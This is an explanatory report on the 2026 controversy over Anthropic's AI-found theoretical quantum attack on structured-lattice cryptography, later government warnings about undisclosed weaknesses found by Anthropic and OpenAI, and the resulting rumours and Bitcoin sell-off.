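The ring and module forms have reductions too, but these start from problems about structured lattices. A fast method for solving those problems would leave the reductions true but less reassuring, because the problems they rely on would be easier than people had assumed. It would not weaken a reduction for unstructured lattices. Anthropic could therefore publish bad news for the structured family and good news for the unstructured one on the same day without contradiction.

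Anthropic found no attack on unstructured lattices, which is a second, weaker reason for confidence. Its strength depends on how hard the company looked, and many systems have turned out to be weak after earlier searches found no attack. But Anthropic did find a major theoretical attack on related structured lattices, so its search was probably serious. CIRG considers the company's findings "meaningful evidence" that the main unstructured systems can resist quantum computers.

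### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic wrote in its statement on the day of publication that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes this and adds that the company tested whether the method could threaten widely deployed schemes and found that it could not. According to Ryan, the first paper also states that the attack is not practical at the sizes used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

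Anthropic had an obvious interest in reassuring the public about its own discovery, but CIRG agreed that the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones and described its scale as "galactic". If the new attack is slower than the earlier ones at every size in use, it gives an attacker no advantage over them, and they were already impractical.

There is much less evidence about whether someone could improve the method enough to use it. Anthropic tried to build a practical attack and failed, which shows that one was not easy for Anthropic to find with the models it had. A practical version may still exist, and next year's models may find it.

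Otto reports that the findings made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long run in the mathematics behind the two standards, although it still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". The standards can be less trustworthy than they were in October and still be safer than RSA and elliptic curves, the main alternatives in use today, because Shor's algorithm would break both of those with a much smaller quantum computer.

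The long run matters because eavesdroppers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Someone who wants to keep a medical record private until 2050 has to consider how the attack might develop over 24 years, even though today's version is harmless.

Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Otto writes that it then published the papers so that other researchers could check the work. The post on X about an Anthropic attack on ring-LWE appeared four days after the drafts went out, so its writer could have heard about the result from someone who had seen a draft or from someone at the MIT workshop. The claim that a lab had broken elliptic-curve signatures came on 15 November, a day before Anthropic shared these drafts, and nothing in the four papers supports it.

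The reassurance in Anthropic's statement applied only to these four papers, though a hurried reader could have taken it to cover AI and encryption in general. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found other weaknesses, which they did not describe.

### "Breaks ML-KEM" and "not really post-quantum"

ML-KEM's design is as hard to break as it was before Anthropic published, because the older attacks are faster than the new one at all three of its permitted sizes. Basis Desk's headline, "Anthropic Algorithm Breaks ML-KEM Encryption", was therefore wrong about the scheme that people use. Anthropic did weaken the assumption that the wider family of problems behind ML-KEM stays very hard for quantum computers as the blocks get longer.

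Even some careful coverage used the language of breaking. Information Age titled its article *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026), and in the ordinary sense of "break", it did not. DeMillo complained about news coverage that described the result as cracking advanced encryption, citing a Wall Street Journal article. Judging by its web address, though, that article's headline said that Anthropic's AI "finds crack in" the standards. That wording is more accurate than "cracks" or "breaks", because a crack is a weakness that may or may not lead to a break.

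A few hours before publication, Aaronson commented that, if the result was correct, some of the main post-quantum schemes were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". This is harder to assess. It is defensible as a theorist's remark about the underlying problems. Cryptographers moved from RSA to lattices because quantum computers seemed to have no dramatic advantage against lattices, and Anthropic has now proved that they have one against structured lattices.

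Quantum computers have a much smaller advantage against ML-KEM than against RSA. Shor's algorithm needs very roughly n³ steps to factor an n-bit number, which for RSA-2048 is 2³³, or about nine billion. A method that took n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2¹²¹ at the same n, even with every constant set to its most favourable value. Calling both RSA and ML-KEM "not post-quantum" hides this difference. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA in practice, but Anthropic's attack would be useless against ML-KEM even on such a machine.

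The comment also goes further than the theorem does for ML-KEM. A designer could strengthen ML-KEM by adding blocks and keeping their length at 256, as NIST did, and the theorem then gives no quasi-polynomial attack. Aaronson had seen the title but perhaps not the formula, and the title doesn't show how much harder the attack gets with each added block. He did add that the attack was reportedly impractical, but someone who remembered only the phrase "not really 'post-quantum'" might have stayed with RSA or elliptic curves, which are less safe against a quantum computer.

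## What outside cryptographers concluded

Much of the coverage on the night of 30 November relied on CIRG to judge how much the quantum attack mattered. CIRG was the panel whose unpublished statement Steve Weis had linked to that weekend. Its assessment came out the same day as Anthropic's four papers.

### The reviewers and what they could check

CIRG reviews new attacks and advises on how to disclose them, communicate with the people affected and plan for resilience. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on Sunday 29 November. According to Brumfiel, many of its members had attended the MIT lattice workshop earlier that month. Several had received Anthropic's drafts about two weeks before the group went public.

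The panel includes Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky, who introduced ring-LWE with Oded Regev in 2010. Lyubashevsky later helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Another member, Nadia Heninger, co-wrote the 2012 study that recovered private keys from badly made network devices. The members work for universities and companies in several countries but serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

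Some panel members had a reason to play the attack down, since they had spent years building structured-lattice cryptography. However, the panel also urged NIST to prioritise additional schemes of other kinds, even less efficient ones. This advice hardly favours people who designed the current standards, so it makes the panel's reassurance easier to believe.

The reassuring quotations in the press were less independent of each other than they looked. Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the two MIT cryptographers who told reporters not to panic, both belong to CIRG, and Brumfiel's three unnamed reviewers may belong to it too. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits, who is not a member, also concluded that the attack breaks none of the standards.

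According to CIRG, Anthropic found no quantum improvement against unstructured lattices and no new attacks by conventional computers. Martin reported the first finding as the panel's own, but CIRG did not establish either one itself. Outside experts can't easily confirm that a company looked hard for further attacks and found none, whereas they can check an attack they are shown. CIRG therefore asks AI labs to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

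### More than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations

The panel estimated how many quantum operations the attack itself would need, after AI models had helped to optimise the method. It concluded that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards.

The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits and is about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Martin suggests imagining that each of those atoms contains a universe, which would make 10¹⁶⁰ atoms. Putting another universe inside each of those atoms would give only 10²⁴⁰.

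NIST intends ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A machine that tested a quintillion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. The number of operations in Anthropic's attack would have to fall by a factor of more than 2⁸⁷² just to reach 2¹²⁸, and each would be a quantum operation, which takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

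Brumfiel's early report gave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of qubits in the machine, but CIRG was counting operations, and one qubit can take part in many operations. The report was still right that such a machine would need more atoms than the universe contains. If each part of the machine had performed a quintillion operations a second since the Big Bang, it would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ by now, so the machine would need more than 10²⁶⁵ parts to have finished.

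Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more", Inquisitr reports. Judging by CIRG's figure, they would have to be considerably larger than the Earth.

### What an improvement would have to change

CIRG considers it "reasonable to expect" that researchers will improve the attack in the near future, but leaves open whether this will make the standards easier to break. A better version might help only with enormous blocks and make no difference at ML-KEM's length of 256.

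After reading the new material, Aaronson updated his post and was more cautious than he had been before publication. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the update. He stressed that the amount of computation also grows exponentially with a polynomial in k, the number of blocks on each side of the table. He wrote that the effect on encryption "might strongly depend" on whether anyone can improve this part of the formula.

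The toy formula used earlier, 2 to the power k³ × (log₂ n)², shows why this matters. The table keeps n at 256 and replaces k³ with smaller powers of k. Each entry is an exponent, so 512 means 2⁵¹² steps. The numbers are invented, and CIRG's estimate for the real attack is far higher.

| | ML-KEM-512 (k = 2) | ML-KEM-768 (k = 3) | ML-KEM-1024 (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy attack with k³ | 512 | 1,728 | 4,096 |
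| Toy attack with k² | 256 | 576 | 1,024 |
| Toy attack with k | 128 | 192 | 256 |
| Key length of the AES version NIST uses as a benchmark | 128 | 192 | 256 |

Going from k³ to k would reduce the work in the toy attack on ML-KEM-512 by a factor of 2³⁸⁴ in one step. Claude's attack on HAWK-256 in July reduced the work by a factor of 2²⁶, and making up a factor of 2⁸⁷² would take 34 successive reductions of that size. Gradual tuning is therefore unlikely to make Anthropic's attack a threat, but a new idea that changes the formula might. Even then, nobody could read a message using an attack that needed 2¹²⁸ quantum operations.

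Ryan's answer to whether the result breaks the standards is "Not yet". He points out that the chance of success also depends heavily on other settings, such as the number the scheme divides by to get its remainders and the size of the deliberate errors. He expects it to take weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards.

### The advice

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because delay would leave people relying on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. A company that kept RSA-2048 for fear of Anthropic's attack would avoid an attack that requires more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations but stay exposed to Shor's algorithm, which requires only about nine billion.

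Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave Martin much the same advice. A spokesperson said that the main goal should be to "design and execute a plan for migration to post-quantum cryptography". The agency already had guidance on this and evidently saw no reason in the papers to change it. The weaknesses that the two labs disclosed on 5 December strengthened the case for migrating, since, according to Anthropic's joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026), they are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

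CIRG advises anyone adopting the current standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM, a higher level means more blocks. In the toy table, moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 at least doubles the exponent in every row. It also makes the public key about twice as long, which most applications can handle.

Ryan's advice to people already using the standards is "Right now, do nothing." He thinks they are more likely to expose data by changing keys or settings in a hurry and making a mistake. This is compatible with the recommendation to use the larger version, because an organisation can choose that version for a new system without rushing to rebuild an old one.

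CIRG also encourages hybrids of schemes "based on different mathematical foundations", so that one mathematical discovery doesn't break both. The common pairing of ML-KEM with X25519 fits this description, but it would not help against a future version of Anthropic's attack, because an attacker with a quantum computer big enough to run that attack could almost certainly also use Shor's algorithm against X25519.

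To protect a message recorded today from an attack in 2045, ML-KEM would need a partner that also resists quantum computers. One candidate is HQC, which, as Otto notes, NIST has chosen as a backup. Its security depends on the difficulty of correcting errors in certain codes, a different problem from finding points in a lattice.

The panel wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more schemes of this kind, "even at some cost in efficiency". ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all use structured lattices, so a single new attack might weaken all three. NIST already has a hash-based alternative for signatures, SLH-DSA, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA-44.

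CIRG also recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another, because more standards would be of little use to an organisation that couldn't switch between them.

### Whether the smaller keys were worth it

Anthropic's result revived an argument about whether NIST should have chosen structured lattices. The algorithm exploits their structure and does not work on unstructured lattices. Aaronson thinks NIST should have accepted larger keys in exchange for a problem "less likely to admit some clever algorithm", as he put it before the papers came out.

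The designers had a reasonable case at the time. A FrodoKEM public key is about twelve times as large as the smallest ML-KEM key, and a browser must send a fresh one for most new connections. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice", so the designers estimated Kyber's strength as if the structure were not there. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quoted this observation on his cr.yp.to blog in June 2026, during a dispute about ML-KEM's safety. He complained that talk of "module structure" covers only one of the places where an attacker might look for a weakness.

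The designers' observation still holds for the keys people use, but no longer for a quantum attack on sufficiently long blocks. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that, in general, weakening the assumption that a problem is hard does not necessarily break a standard that relies on it. So far, nobody has shown that ML-KEM's users lost any security by accepting the structure.

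Aaronson's argument is about the attacks that might come next, and past cases are mixed. In 2016 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski showed that a quantum computer could quickly find fairly short distances in a simple kind of structured lattice. The distances were not short enough to threaten the main encryption schemes, and ML-KEM was still unbroken ten years later. But SIKE went from respected candidate to broken within weeks in 2022. Neither case is a reliable guide to how fast AI models will improve on Anthropic's method.

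There may also be a compromise between ML-KEM and a fully unstructured scheme. Brumfiel's reviewers said a relatively simple change to lattice-based methods could protect against the attack if it ever became practical. Judging by the formula, using more blocks might be enough and would keep some of the space savings.

The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes more alarm than CIRG's statement does. Its opening lists "alarmed chatter" among the clues that preceded the announcement. But an expert could be alarmed by the result and still agree with CIRG that nobody's data was at risk. Specialists had studied ring-LWE for 16 years before an AI model found a quantum attack that one of Brumfiel's reviewers called a surprise. Even if this attack never becomes usable, people who build systems to last for decades have good reason to worry about what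 the next model will find. Aaronson said cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility".

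## The government warnings and the labs' joint statement of December

On Wednesday 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting encryption already in use. At first, outsiders could not tell whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the government had been referring to other weaknesses, which the two companies had found separately and would not describe.

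### Two statements on the same day

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the US government's secrets, issued the more alarming statement. It urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). In the main passage, quoted by Schneier in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the NSA wrote that the companies' discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

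The NSA also signed a calmer statement that day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies wrote that "American SI companies" (SI is their abbreviation for Super Intelligence) had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They assessed, in consultation with the companies, that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

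Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The NSA put its name to both on the same day, and although they sound contradictory, they can both be true. "Significant" describes how much harm a threat could do, "immediate" how soon, and "widespread" to how many people. A flaw that let a hostile state read diplomatic messages in 2030 would be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA also called the discoveries and quantum computers together "a significant threat", without saying how serious the discoveries would be on their own.

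The tone differs mostly because the audiences differ. Diplomatic and military secrets can stay sensitive for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Military equipment also lasts a long time. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Someone choosing a radio that will stay in service until 2045 has to decide now which encryption it can run, even if no attack is possible for years. Most people's phones and browsers, by contrast, receive new encryption through routine updates.

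*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, similarly thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

But the audience does not explain everything. In its release, the NSA also pointed out that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography, and the three agencies wanted industry as a whole to upgrade quickly. Neither statement gave readers any way to judge how strong the attacks were, so an ordinary company could reasonably conclude that it should hurry but could not tell how much.

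The guidance that the NSA published with its release is poor evidence about the discoveries, though some readers looked there for clues. The agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use. As Matishak and Martin point out, however, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and it had not approved any of them for national security systems. It therefore had a reason to list them whatever the companies had found.

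Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, issued their own statement on 2 December supporting a faster transition. Two of the eight had made the discoveries, and the other six could support the transition without having checked them. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti was "fairly surprised" by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

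The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was accurate, since nobody had published any. But the US government's statements were much better evidence of a weakness than the German review of 30 November, because the US agencies were describing discoveries that companies had reported to them, while the German agency was checking a rumour.

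### Confirmation from Britain

On Thursday 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the American warning concerned a discovery separate from the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery affected different algorithms, which people already use, and that Anthropic's published research was "not in the same ballpark". "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

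A company that sells AI gains when people believe its models can do astonishing things, so the story became more credible when Whitehouse, a government expert, called the result "valid". His confirmation was not fully independent, though. He said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report whether British mathematicians had checked it themselves. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

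He was more forthcoming about the danger. He said there was "no immediate threat" and that people "should not worry about their bank account security". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". This suggests that an attack would take more money or expertise than criminals have. It also fits the explanation that the NSA was most worried about government secrets.

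Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the companies' breakthroughs might pose a serious risk to encryption, but saw the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

Britain did not change its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the dates were not optional, though some people might have treated them that way. He no longer accepted the argument that quantum computers able to break encryption "may never turn up". That argument always relied on hardware improving slowly, and it does not apply to a mathematical weakness that an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. Whitehouse did not say whether the new discovery was such a weakness.

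He also estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, which is reassuring about eavesdropping but not about forged signatures. The NCSC published *Cryptographic agility* (2026) on the same day, advising organisations that cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to".

Late that afternoon, NIST posted a short statement saying that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian noticed that this wording seems to cover only the published lattice papers and not the private disclosures. On Thursday evening, the public therefore still had no clear statement that the new standards were secure against the secret findings too.

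### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Saturday that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They said that these were the discoveries the government had referred to on 2 December and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they did not name any affected algorithm.

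OpenAI published the same text on its own site with its own name first, so the statement is a single agreed account. The labs had also consulted the US government closely "on what to disclose and when", and the government had consulted the companies before issuing its assessment. The labs, the US agencies and the NCSC all said that there was no immediate danger to the public, but their assurances go back to the same small group of people. Reliance on shared sources also weakened the November rumours, but the people behind these assurances had access to the findings and put their names or their institutions' names to what they said.

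The word "separately" is worrying because if two teams can find such weaknesses within a few months, a third team with similar models might too. The labs made a related point, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

According to the labs, the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Engineers can fix an ordinary security flaw by correcting the program, but to fix a mathematical weakness they have to replace the encryption method, or at least change how they use it. Even then, traffic that eavesdroppers have already recorded stays exposed.

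Someone else could also have found the weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, since it employs many mathematicians and guards its codebreaking successes closely. Only people with access to classified information can answer this. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", but he could say only what his agency and its partners were willing to reveal.

The labs wrote of "weaknesses" and did not say that encryption had been broken. A weakness could be anything from a theoretical attack that no one could run to one that a rich government could carry out at great expense. The labs ruled out an immediate threat to the public, the most frightening possibility, but their wording left different possibilities open from those left open by the officials' wording.

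| Who | Date | What they ruled out | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | 2 December | An "immediate and widespread threat" | A threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but later |
| Whitehouse | 3 December | Any "immediate threat" | A later threat, chiefly from governments |
| Burnham's office | 3 December | Imminent danger and pervasive danger | A limited danger later |
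| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | An "immediate threat to the public" | A threat to governments, or to the public later |

Read strictly, the statements in the first and last rows allow for a foreign intelligence service using such an attack on a few valuable targets today, but Whitehouse's statement does not. Treating the gaps in the American wording as hints would be a mistake, because officials often choose cautious phrases for things they can't guarantee.

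The labs' own plans are more informative than any of these phrases. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish the most critical ones sooner. The labs know the details of the weaknesses, and their schedule is three and a half years ahead of the 2030 deadline for key agreement on the most sensitive federal systems. Moving a large company's systems this fast is expensive and can cause failures, which suggests that the labs take the weaknesses seriously. They also have other reasons to move quickly. They are unusually attractive targets because a rival state would very much like to steal their models, and they could hardly wait until 2030 after urging everyone else to hurry.

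The deadline also supports the labs' claim that there was no immediate threat, because it means they expect to rely partly on the older methods for up to seven more months. A company that believed anyone could already break into its systems would probably disconnect them or find a stopgap within days. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent.

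The labs are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In November, a sceptic could fairly ask anyone who claimed a break to post a factor or a forged signature. The labs could not easily do that without revealing which method was weak. The public therefore has no result it can check and must rely on statements from the labs and the governments.

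### How the findings differ from the lattice papers

The lattice papers, which Anthropic produced alone, concern the newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and anyone can read the proofs. The December findings are weaknesses that both labs found in other cryptography. The labs say the newer standards rest on "different math principles that do not share the same weaknesses".

Because most browsers already use ML-KEM, the phrase "currently in use" could easily have led a reader on 2 December to think that the NSA was warning about Anthropic's attack on ML-KEM. Matishak and Martin noticed two signs that the warning might be about something else: the NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Whitehouse confirmed this the next day, and the labs did so on Saturday.

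The two sets of results also affect the case for post-quantum cryptography in opposite ways. The lattice papers made some people wonder whether to trust the new algorithms, while the December findings weaken part of what those algorithms are meant to replace. Somebody who confused the two might delay adopting ML-KEM after hearing that AI had found weaknesses in encryption, even though the weaknesses that worried the NSA were a reason to adopt it sooner.

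### The November claims after the December statements

The public now had enough evidence to settle some of the rumours. The verdicts below go by what had become public by 6 December.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A lab has broken ECDSA | Undecided |
| Anthropic has an attack on ring-LWE | Borne out in part |
| Lab insiders hint at fast factoring | Undecided |
| "The end to privacy" | False |
| A lab has proved P = NP | False as a description of the disclosed findings |
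| A lab has cracked RSA-2048 | False, if the Financial Times is right |
| ML-KEM is broken | False |
| Labs are holding back models because they can break codes | Undecided |

The claim about RSA-2048 had spread furthest, with help from Elon Musk. The Financial Times reported that the labs' findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The labs' statement did not mention RSA, so this conclusion depends on the newspaper's reporting. The tracker America 2.0 had listed a lab's confirmation and an official warning among the developments that would make the rumour more credible. Both now existed, but nobody had named the cryptography they concerned, so neither is evidence that RSA-2048 was broken.

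The earlier rumour about fast factoring is harder to judge because it was vaguer. It would contradict the Financial Times report if the method could factor a 2,048-bit number in practice, but not if it was faster only in theory. The insiders' friend of a friend did not say which kind of method they meant, and nobody has published either kind.

The Rupture Brief notes that the labs did not say whether the mathematics of elliptic curves, which ECDSA relies on, was affected. Their silence is not evidence either way, since they did not say whether any other older method was affected. Various people have guessed, some citing unnamed sources, but none has produced a forged signature or anything else outsiders could test.

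The ring-LWE claim was right about the company and the problem, but Anthropic's attack was only theoretical. The December weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, so they can't make that attack practical, and the headlines about a broken ML-KEM remain false.

The labs' statement implies that whatever they found was not a proof that P = NP. Such a proof would apply to both the old and new standards, so the two would share a weakness, at least in theory. The labs wrote that the new standards do not share the weaknesses in question. A lab could still be hiding such a proof separately, but nobody has given any reason to believe this.

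"The end to privacy" is wrong because the labs found weaknesses in only some cryptography, and new standards without those weaknesses already exist. Even if an attacker could fully exploit every weakness, people could still communicate privately by using the new standards. Some messages recorded in the past might become readable, which would be bad for the people who sent them but would not end privacy.

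The labs have made clear that codebreaking ability affects how they handle their models. They test for it before release, have tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards. They did not say that codebreaking ability had delayed a release. Anthropic's chief executive had given other reasons for his company's delay in November, and the December statement does not contradict him.

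The rumour that an AI company had secretly broken the encryption protecting banking, messaging and Bitcoin was partly true. Two companies had secret results about cryptography that people rely on, but neither has said that it can break a system in use. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

It is also impossible to tell whether any of the November posts came from a leak of these results. The labs found the weaknesses "in recent months", so they probably knew about at least some of them when the first post appeared on 15 November. But the dates and subject of the results are secret, so the posts cannot be checked against them.

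## Effects on markets and security staff, and the dispute over the labs' conduct

Bitcoin lost about half its value between 4 November and 5 December, and many headlines blamed fears about encryption. Those fears clearly moved the price in December, but the evidence that the November rumours did so is much weaker. Nearly all of the fall came either before the first post on Thorn's list or after the US government's warning of 2 December.

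### Bitcoin before and during the rumours

Early on 5 December Bitcoin fell below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), implying a starting price of about $82,000. It briefly fell below $72,000 on 12 November, which Ishtiaque (2026), in *Bitcoin Loses $72K as $550B Vanishes From Cryptocurrency Market*, blamed on forced sales, worries about inflation and withdrawals from funds that hold bitcoins for investors. By 15 November, the day someone posted that a lab had broken ECDSA, Bitcoin was heading towards $63,000, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Slides Toward $63,000 as Weekend Selling Tests Market Confidence* (2026). It closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day after Anthropic published its lattice papers, according to the Rupture Brief.

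| Period | Main news about encryption | Approximate price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–15 November | None of the posts on Thorn's list yet | $82,000 to $63,000 | −23% |
| 15 November–1 December | The rumours, the press coverage and the lattice papers | $63,000 to $59,600 | −5% |
| 1–5 December | The government warnings | $59,600 to $41,000 | −31% |

Bitcoin ended the middle period only slightly lower, despite Musk's reply about RSA-2048 and a weekend of stories about "bombshells". Its price may have swung a lot within that period.

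The first post also gave the supposed break of ECDSA as the reason for a price fall that was already under way. The fall may have helped to produce the rumour, because people who are losing money look for an explanation, and a secret codebreaking AI is a more exciting one than inflation.

Some later accounts attributed too much of Bitcoin's fall to the encryption rumours. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, wrote that encryption panic had "routed" Bitcoin, which had fallen more than 40% since 4 September. But the first post on Thorn's list came ten weeks later. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, traces the downward trend to October and a $6.3 billion breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, quotes the data firm Trading Economics, which also blamed uncertainty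 about US regulation and expectations of tighter Federal Reserve policy.

### What moved the price in December

The fall that began on the night of 2 December is much more strongly linked to encryption. The US agencies had issued their statements that day, but Bitcoin was still at about $59,300 when Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, began posting about them on X. Prince wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". When someone asked whether RSA-2048 had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the reply. By the next morning Bitcoin had dropped 14%, to about $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours.

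Prince's posts came just before the fall, but traders were also still reacting to the government warnings. Torpey mentions another possible trigger: four Bitcoin wallets untouched since about 2010 each moved 50 bitcoins to addresses that hide their public keys. A nervous trader could have taken this to mean that the owners had inside information.

Forced selling then made the fall larger. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 can buy $100,000 worth of bitcoins, but a 10% fall wipes out the trader's own money. To protect the loan, the exchange automatically sells the bitcoins before the price falls that far, and the sale pushes the price down further. A 14% fall would force the sale of any position worth more than about seven times what the trader had put up. Exchanges closed more than $2 billion of such positions, so some of the selling was automatic and did not reflect traders'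 views on cryptography.

On 3 December, Bitcoin fell 11.8% while shares were flat and gold rose, according to Causa Markets' *The market is pricing a risk to bitcoin’s signatures* (2026). That makes general worry about the economy a less likely cause of Bitcoin's fall, but it doesn't rule out a loss of faith in cryptocurrencies for some other reason, such as the Binance breach. Ether, XRP and Solana also fell sharply that day, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), but they use elliptic-curve signatures too, so their fall fits either explanation. Two days later, ether was at its lowest since the end of 2022 (International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026)).

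The South African news site TechCentral reported in a headline on 4 December that "quantum-safe tokens" were surging while Bitcoin sank. This is better evidence of why investors sold, because those worried about signatures had a reason to buy such tokens and those who had simply lost faith in cryptocurrencies did not. Cybersecurity shares were also soaring, according to a Yahoo Finance report linked in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, thought that fears about cryptography explained Thursday's selling "in significant part", which seems about right.

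The next fall is harder to match with a particular piece of news. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reported that the price was back above $54,000 late on Thursday morning. It was close to $50,000 on Friday morning and below $42,000 early on Saturday, although nobody had disclosed a new weakness during that time. The bank Standard Chartered had halved its 2027 forecast to $100,000, warning that Bitcoin's decentralised governance could slow the move to new encryption. A bank can order its engineers to replace a signature method, but Bitcoin's developers and users have to agree on a change, and the owners then have to move their coins.

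Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, described Bitcoin's price as a "prediction market" on whether the upgrade would arrive before quantum computers did. On that view, the price could fall a long way even if every trader believed Bitcoin's signatures were still secure. Most traders had only the same vague statements as everyone else, so the fall is not evidence that anyone had broken the signatures.

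The clearest reaction to a single piece of news came on Saturday, when Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the labs' reassuring joint statement. Few other causes could have acted in so short a time, so the statement probably caused the rise of about 3%. The gain had disappeared by mid-afternoon. The price was back above $48,000 on Monday 7 December, according to International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026).

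### The cost to security staff

Paul Walsh, who has long worked in cybersecurity, complained that his colleagues had to drop legitimate research to investigate the rumours, so that they could give informed answers to journalists, partners and customers. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, gives no figures or examples, so the time lost can't be judged from his account. His complaint is plausible, though, because Germany's cybersecurity agency, for one, had put its experts to work on the RSA-2048 claim.

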